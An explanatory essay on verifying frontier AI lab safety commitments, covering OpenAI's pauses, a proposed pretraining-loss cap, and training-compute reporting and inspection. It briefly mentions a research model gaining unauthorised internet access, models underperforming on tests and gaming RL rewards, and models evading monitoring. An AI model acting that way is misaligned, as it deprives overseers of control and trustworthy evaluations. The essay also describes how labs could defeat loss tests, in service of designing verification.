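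In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI itself decides whether to proceed, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval.

Academic critics doubt that AI safety cases have sound foundations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them as being at an early stage and sets out to rethink it using the older practice in safety-critical industries. That practice has a mixed record. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the listed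 hazards unresolved. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases, that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

Anthropic's August risk report illustrates what an assessor would face. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, several of them divided further, with conclusions such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". An argument that needed eight independent claims to be true, each with a 95 percent chance, would have only a 66 percent chance of holding. Anthropic's argument is stronger than that because some of its claims describe backups in case others fail. But an outsider cannot calculate the overall risk from these phrases, and two experts who read the same evidence could mean quite different odds by "somewhat unlikely". Writing the claims down does let others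 see which one was false when something goes wrong.

### What outsiders could learn from two pauses

OpenAI has paused work for safety reasons twice. The first pause lasted two weeks in August 2026. In the second, from 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. These are the clearest cases so far of a frontier lab halting work over safety, and both were presumably expensive.

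Outsiders could confirm very little about either pause. They could compare the dates of OpenAI's announcements and check whether a new model appeared sooner than a pause would allow. But customers can keep using released models when training stops, so a pause has no obvious effect outside the company. A competitor could not tell a complete halt from one in which a few large runs continued under another name. Employees would know, and the company that operates the data centre might. The Accord, which OpenAI signed during the second pause, does not require a signatory to tell the others that it has stopped, or why.

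The announcements also don't make clear whether OpenAI had to pause. The August post's title mentions "cyber-critical capabilities", which resembles the name of the Critical level in the company's framework, which requires safeguards during development. A mandatory pause would give a rival different evidence about whether to trust the framework than a voluntary precaution would. To show which it was, the lab would have to register the trigger in advance, report the result that set it off, and state what must be true before training resumes. A fixed two-week pause is easy to verify, but completing it doesn't show that the problem has been resolved.

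One of OpenAI's later measures would be simple to test. The company says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An assessor inside the company could pick a training job at random, give the order without warning, and time how long the output takes to stop. Repeated drills would show whether the lab can stop a job, but not whether its managers would order a halt to the company's most important run.

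## The proposal to cap pretraining loss

The labs' danger thresholds all depend on someone's judgement of what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a calculated measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own loss curve and argued that a limit on loss alone would have serious drawbacks. So far this is the only capability limit that rival labs have debated with data.

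### How to calculate loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To find the loss, a researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

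perplexity = e^*L*

Suppose the text is "Close the door" and each word is one token. The model gives "Close" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "the" 0.8 after "Close", and "door" 0.5 after "Close the". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (1.61, 0.22 and 0.69), which is 0.84. The perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.3, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1.

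Pretraining loss measures prediction and does not directly show whether a model can complete a task. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) nevertheless finds it fascinating how well the loss still tracks models' perceived performance.

Under the proposed cap, a lab would promise not to let its model's pretraining loss fall below an agreed value. The cap is a floor on loss because better models have lower losses. To evade the limit, a lab would have to make its model look worse at prediction than it is.

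### OpenAI's case for common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques AI developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stands, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent.

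OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published figures start with GPT-3.5, from 2022, and are measured on internal code that the company keeps out of its training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects the next new abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

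Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would not cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. One such tool would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Labs would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

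On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said labs should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and suggested that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not give a number or say who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach.

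In a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the lab, but no lab can break the rule until somebody sets a value.

The monitoring milestone must be defined as exactly as the loss. If each lab decides for itself when its monitoring is good enough, it can lift its own limit whenever it likes. The labs could define the milestone as a test result, such as a lab's monitors catching 95 percent of the violations that an outside team plants among ordinary work.

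Choosing the limit is also hard, because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, much like the rule that initially assigns an unfamiliar relative of Ebola to the highest biosafety level. It would also carry the antitrust risk of any agreement between competitors to hold back a product.

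### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and offered to collaborate on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that the aim is to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

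Loss has other properties that would help a protocol. It falls gradually during pretraining, so a lab can see a limit approaching and stop. Two assessors who run the same weights on the same text with the same software will measure practically the same loss, whereas the result of a danger test can depend on luck and on how hard the assessor tries.

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The reply's comparison uses Anthropic's internal capability index, which puts general ability on one scale. The table's figures for this index come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. Its other scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and use Epoch's public index, which combines many benchmarks.

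| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

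OpenAI's o3 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and it also beats GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss. The two indexes match closely, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. The best score on Epoch AI's scale has recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so the gap between the first GPT-4o and o3 equals a little over a year of progress.

The same thing happened to the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning. Yet Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress.

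The second objection is that a lab can change the measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. For example, a model that has only seen code with a file name at the top may predict the same code less well when the file name is missing. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter such gaming.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores may find ways to earn them that its makers did not intend. Labs at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and jump ahead when the limit is lifted.

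These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. The labs disagree mainly about what the "other measurements" should be. In response, Kaplan proposes jointly tracking overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan also calls for independent testers and for evaluators embedded in the labs.

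Kaplan's measures track the danger more closely than loss does, but they are harder to check, because models may underperform in tests and nobody can observe how fast research would go without AI. A protocol could make loss one of several limits and require labs to stay within all of them.

Published loss curves have already given outsiders useful information. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Without the charts, competitors and governments would have had to guess how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its released ones.

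### How soon a limit would bind

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The figures were the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's code. The paper fits two straight lines to the losses by date, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

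A lab with a loss of 0.76 would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate. If the recent rate continues, labs that spend a year negotiating a limit may pass it before they agree on it.

But the second line covers only about nine months of models from one company, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tests them on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. An improvement in coding would still be real, but a shared limit would have to distinguish it from a general advance.

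### How much a cap would slow progress

If ability can rise while loss stays fixed, a cap would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much ability rises at fixed loss, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, the version before later training, on nine sets of code, web pages and other text. All of the text dated from after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it.

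Ivanov then fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch AI index:

score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Loss and date together explain 90 percent of the variation in scores. The yearly gain for models with the same loss, *c*, is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast (6.9 / 13.3), with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. The results were nearly the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on other text, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

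If the central estimate carried over to frontier labs, two years under a cap would produce about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov treats halving the rate of progress as the most a cap could achieve, and doubts that the result necessarily transfers. The labs in the sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, and ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than it did in the sample. But some open models learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones, and that source of progress might shrink if the leading labs slowed down.

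A slowdown of this size could still be worthwhile if labs used the extra time to improve their monitoring. But a government could not rely on a loss limit to keep AI below some level of ability.

### A common test

Outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's, because each lab measures loss on its own private code. Code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.75 at one lab might correspond to 0.85 at another. Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable. A rule to stop training at a loss of 0.70 has no common meaning until every lab uses the same test.

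Ivanov's study shows that one person can put models from many developers on one scale, given their weights. Frontier labs keep theirs secret, so a common test would need a neutral custodian to hold the text and supervise the scoring. It could work like this:

1. The custodian collects fresh code and prose that no lab has seen, and keeps it secret.
2. When pretraining ends, the lab gives the custodian a cryptographic hash of the weights.
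3. The custodian brings the text on a sealed machine to the lab's data centre, confirms that the weights match the hash, and runs its own scoring software.
4. The software records the probabilities for every token, and the custodian publishes only the loss.
5. Before reinforcement learning begins, the custodian confirms that the lab is starting from the weights with that hash.

The weights stay in the lab, which never gets to keep the text, but both sides still have to trust the machine. The lab will worry that the machine could copy the weights, and the custodian will worry that the lab could read the machine's memory. Engineers from each side would have to inspect the hardware and software in advance.

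The text must be long enough that the measured loss stays stable when the custodian replaces it. Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average is 2 / √10,000, or 0.02, which is as wide as the window from 0.68 to 0.70. With a million tokens, it is 0.002. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the custodian would need more tokens than this for the same precision. The custodian should also score several older models on both the old and new texts to keep the scale consistent.

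### Ways to defeat the test

Contamination, where test material gets into the training data, makes a model look better than it is. That helps a lab on an ordinary benchmark, but a lab under a loss limit wants its model to look worse, so contamination is more likely to hurt an honest lab. If a model has memorised a tenth of the text and has a loss of 0.76 on the rest, its measured loss is about 0.9 × 0.76, or 0.68, and it would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70 when it had not.

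Contaminated text can also make the limit too lax. If the custodian sets the limit by scoring existing models on text they have memorised, the models' losses will be too low, and so will the limit. A lab that obtained the secret text could also train its model to predict those passages badly. Using fresh text for each test is the best protection against all of these problems.

Changing the tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, is an easier way to raise the reported loss. GPT-3 used about 50,000 different tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger set usually contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them and each is harder to predict. For example, if a model's negative logarithms for a 1,000-character file add up to 170 and it splits the file into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.68.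 If it splits the file into 225 tokens and predicts the file as a whole equally well, its loss is 0.76, which makes the lab seem a whole generation further back.

Dividing by characters fixes this, giving 0.17 either way. Ivanov made this kind of correction. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have done so when it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, GPT-4o would look worse on the company's curve than it should.

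A lab could also spoil the probabilities on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it may be extremely capable. A less conspicuous trick would be to add a dummy token that never occurs in real text and give it a 10 percent probability everywhere. Every real token's probability would then shrink by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.785. Afterwards the lab could delete the dummy token and recover the original model.

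A custodian that sees the full list of probabilities would notice the dummy token, and could undo simpler distortions by rescaling the probabilities before calculating the loss. It could catch subtler distortions by briefly training a copy of the model on similar text, inside the lab, and checking whether the loss drops suspiciously fast. The protocol should apply the limit to the lowest loss that the custodian obtains by any agreed method.

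A lab could also submit its model for scoring, pass, and then resume pretraining under another name. To prevent this, the protocol would have to count any later training on text prediction as pretraining, and require a new score before the lab uses the model or trains it further. The custodian could enforce this rule only with access to the records of the later training stages.

None of these precautions would reveal an undeclared model that the lab trained elsewhere. To detect one, an outsider would need an account of how much computing power the lab has and how the lab used it. Even that account would not show the hidden model's loss, since efficient methods can reach a low loss with surprisingly little compute, and 机器之心 reports that outsiders have often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models.

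## Reporting training compute

Training compute leaves evidence outside the lab, in chip deliveries, cloud invoices and electricity bills, while a model's loss is recorded only in the lab's own files. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Governments already use compute to decide which models need special attention, but they rely on the labs to calculate it.

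### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Labs budget their compute in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training starts. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission publishes a list of these models but need not publish their compute.

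California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. This threshold only determines which developers and models the law covers. A lab doesn't have to report its compute total to anyone, so outsiders cannot see how close a model came to the threshold or how the lab calculated the total.

The United States briefly required something closer to advance notice of training runs. Under Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, companies had to tell the federal government about planned and current training above 10²⁶ operations. The order also covered very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order at least showed that such reporting was administratively workable. But none of the EU, the US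 or the UK, where testing is voluntary, has set up an independent technical check on the figures companies declare.

### A notice filed before the run

Belfield lists eight things a lab could disclose before a frontier run, and weighs publishing each one against showing it only to a government.

| Item | What it would let others do | Main reason to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Prepare tests and public services | Rivals could time their own releases to compete |
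| Expected compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Pretraining data | Spot warning signs, such as biological sequences | Reveals valuable sources |
| Expected capability | Prepare for new risks | Reveals likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the lab would notice a surprise | Could expose weaknesses to attackers |
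| Location, owner, power source and size of the cluster | Connect the run to a physical site | Could help attackers and reveal costs |
| Security measures | Judge the risk of theft | Would help attackers |
| Evaluators, with their resources and time | See whether testing will be rushed | Probably little, since this says nothing about how the model works |

Reporting should add little work for labs, because they need nearly all this information to plan the run. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, and Belfield suggests publishing a limited version of the sensitive items while giving governments the full version. Filing with a government also carries less antitrust risk than sharing plans privately with competitors.

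Comparing the figures in a notice can expose a problem. Suppose a lab declares a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will occupy 100,000 chips for 56 days. The chips would average only a fifth of their maximum speed, which is suspiciously slow for a well-managed run. The lab might have a good explanation, such as a plan to use half the chips for something else.

### Two ways to calculate the compute

Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for any one token. Many current models leave most of their weights idle at each step. For every token, each active weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. So

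training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
= 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³)
= 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Someone who knows nothing about the model but has records of the hardware can reach the same figure:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time
= 50,000 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.40 × 4.8 million seconds
= 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The time is about 56 days, and the peak speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, given delays such as waiting for data.

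This run falls 4 percent short of California's threshold. At 50 percent utilisation, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time and exceed it. An inspector with perfect records of the chips and dates would therefore still need the lab's utilisation logs to tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

Engineering choices can also change the total. To save memory, a lab may have its chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If it does this throughout, each weight takes part in about eight operations per token, and the total rises to 1.28 × 10²⁶. A protocol has to specify whether repeated operations count. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumed the wrong format would get the total wrong by about a factor of two.

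The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act accept estimates within 30 percent. For the invented run, that range is 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A shared protocol could allow for this error by applying its duties from 70 percent of the compute limit and requiring labs to report the parameters, tokens, chip-hours and number format behind each total.

Outsiders who lack these inputs can be off by much more. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, an experienced observer, revises an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The old guess of 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter implies 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov changed the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which implies 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old guess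 was probably about four times too high.

### What belongs in the total

The six-operations formula describes pretraining. A lab that reported only pretraining could move work into later stages and stay below any limit. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither text settles every case, but the following rules would cover the main ones. The examples assume that a model performs two operations per active weight for each token it generates.

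| Work | Proposed rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count the model's attempts, including discarded ones, and the training on them | A 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them: 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training | Count the compute used to write it | The same model writes 5 trillion tokens: 4 × 10²⁴ |
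| Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one | Count the stronger model's answers, and state its own training compute separately | A small model needs 6 × 10²⁴ to learn from one that took 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Reused models | Add up every earlier stage | A run of 8 × 10²⁵, then another of 4 × 10²⁵: 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The reinforcement learning in the first row alone would raise the hypothetical model's training compute from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold.

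Distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate a stronger "teacher" model, is the hardest case. If the reported total leaves out the teacher's training compute, a lab can produce a very capable small model that appears to have used almost no compute. But if the total includes all of the teacher's compute, thousands of models that took little compute to distill would exceed the limit, including many that learned only a narrow skill. Reporting the model's own compute and the teacher's separately lets an assessor see where the model's abilities came from without treating its training as a frontier run.

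The rule on reused models may matter more as labs change how they train models. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue pretraining existing models instead of starting again each time. A lab that does this could keep improving one model for years without ever starting a run large enough to report.

Ordinary customer traffic can also become training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log of all of a company's computing, in which each entry for a model's use shows whether the output feeds into training. The log would also cover failed experiments, which add nothing to a particular model's compute total but help a lab find better methods.

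### Four ways to check a declaration

The maturity ratings for records and secure hardware in this table come from Ansari.

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Maturity in 2026 | Can it find an undeclared run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and power records | How many chips were busy, and for how long | Low, because companies already keep the records | Usable now | Sometimes, at sites and cloud providers that share their records |
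| Chip inventory | The most computing the lab could have done | Moderate: site visits and tracking of rented chips | Usable with a cooperative lab | Yes on listed chips, if the lab accounts for all their time |
| Training snapshots, partly re-run | That the declared steps produced the declared model | A few percent of the run's compute, plus a data centre both sides trust | Partly usable; snapshots made by the chips may be years away | Only if inspectors can take snapshots from chips themselves |
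| Secure hardware | How many operations a chip performed | Years of development by chip makers | No working prototype | Yes on chips that have it |

Cloud companies record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. These records would confirm the hardware side of the calculation, except for utilisation. But each provider's records cover only its own services, so a lab could split a run among several providers or use its own data centre. Electricity use is harder to hide, since 50,000 H100s and their cooling draw roughly 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. However, a power meter can't distinguish training from serving customers or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyses network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions,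 but nobody has systematically tested it against a lab that disguises its work.

An inspector learns more from counting chips than from counting vials of anthrax, because chips don't multiply. If the inspector knows how many chips a lab has, the lab can be made to explain what each was doing. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The lab produces a certificate for every job, showing how much computing it used, and the certificates must add up to the lab's total capacity. If the lab hid a run, it would have chip-hours it couldn't explain.

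The sum is accurate only if the list of chips is complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the computing power a developer uses differs from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent. An inspector would therefore need to match the developer's records with those of the companies it rents from. Chips that nobody has connected to the developer are a bigger gap. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, so a secret run on 50,000 H100s would use about 0.25% of the total.

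**Training snapshots.** In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a run by repeating parts of it. A simple version has three steps:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and immediately sends an outside body its hash.
2. Afterwards the lab provides the full training record, including the data, their order and the software settings.
3. An assessor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results.

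If the lab left out some of the training, the recorded steps would not lead to the final weights. Suppose it divided the run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50. An assessor who repeated 60 at random would find at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6 percent of the run's compute. The assessor must also confirm that the first snapshot contains random starting values, or the lab could begin with a model it had already trained in secret. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so even an accurately reported interval won't match exactly when repeated, and the two sides have to agree on a tolerance.

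The assessor would see everything a lab most wants to protect, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust. It also describes later versions in which individual chips could occasionally save part of the weights, or a hash of them, ideally with a digital signature. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. In 2025 the paper rated this approach moderately feasible and one to five years away.

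Secure hardware could count a chip's operations and stop the chip when it reached a limit. One design scatters 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each circuit would be physically exposed to tampering. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but they were built to find faults, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against a determined cheater.

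Sealed hardware has an advantage over the other methods when a lab wants to prove that it has not exceeded the compute limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how it could verify every job in a data centre without revealing the job's content, and show that none contributed to a run above the limit. Ansari cites estimates that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Even if work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the technology would not be in widespread use until sometime between late 2031 and 2034, so a protocol for the next generation of models will have to rely on records and inventories.

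### Frontier models below the threshold

Reporting training compute would be of little use if the most dangerous models used too little compute to count. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that on 4 December 2026, in the reply to OpenAI's proposal on loss, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included some that set new performance records. backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not simply moved the work to a stage it didn't count.

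The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). In March 2025, Willison (2025) had already quoted a note from a writer who said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, "though future models will be much bigger".

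If a frontier model needs less hardware than governments assumed, a secret project can fit into a smaller building. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres. Another participant in the discussion concludes that a pause in AI development could not last as long as its supporters hoped.

Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Fable 5. If later improvements tripled efficiency, a competitor would still need 10²⁶ to match it. This is speculation about private figures, but Anthropic's own statement is so far no easier to check, because it gives no totals for individual models and, as Nesov notes, leaves the number format unclear.

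A more practical answer is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Ansari cites an opposing recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the compute used for frontier models has grown so fast that a fixed threshold covers more and more of them.

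The two proposals serve different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the few largest projects has to rise as everyone's runs grow. If the aim is to catch every model above some level of ability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the threshold after *t* years would be

*T*(*t*) = 10²⁶ / 3^*t*

The compute threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Safety rules need a falling threshold because an equally capable model is just as dangerous when it is trained with less compute. The labs could agree in advance on a formula for lowering the threshold and have an outside body update the efficiency estimate every six months.

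But lowering the threshold makes hidden runs harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 5,000 of the chips in the earlier example, or 0.025 percent of the world's supply, for 56 days. A lower threshold also covers more developers, many of them far behind the frontier. Applying it only to large companies, as Anthropic proposes, limits the burden but could exempt a small company with an unusually efficient method. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for showing that models below it are safe.

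### Reporting a whole company's compute

A company's total compute use can be large even when each of its training runs is small. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Much of this spending pays for experiments that never become part of a released model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development accounted for most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third.

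A report covering the whole company would include the experiments that make later runs so efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute accounts for more of the company's recent speed-up than METR estimated, and uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same labour, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 percent (1 − 0.5^0.45). To halve the rate of progress, a company would have to cut its research compute by almost four-fifths. The exponents are uncertain, but a regulator who wanted to slow progress by limiting research compute would need to know how much compute the company used in total and what it was used for.

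Anthropic has published part of that information. It estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute, and research led by AI used about 12 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Without the total in chip-hours, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher safety share next year would mean more safety work or less other research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators working inside the company will monitor these figures, which would be considerably better than relying on the company's own estimate.

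Dean and Larsen propose a fuller report every two weeks. It would show how all of a company's chip-hours were split among serving customers, safeguards, research that improves capabilities, other research, and idle time. In their hypothetical example, 66 percent goes to improving capabilities, and a slowdown agreement cuts this to 20 percent. A third-party auditor would check the underlying log, and the company would publish descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.

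Sampling makes mislabelling risky. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰), though readers would still have to recognise it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They note that the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does, would give labs no reason to shift compute to safety.

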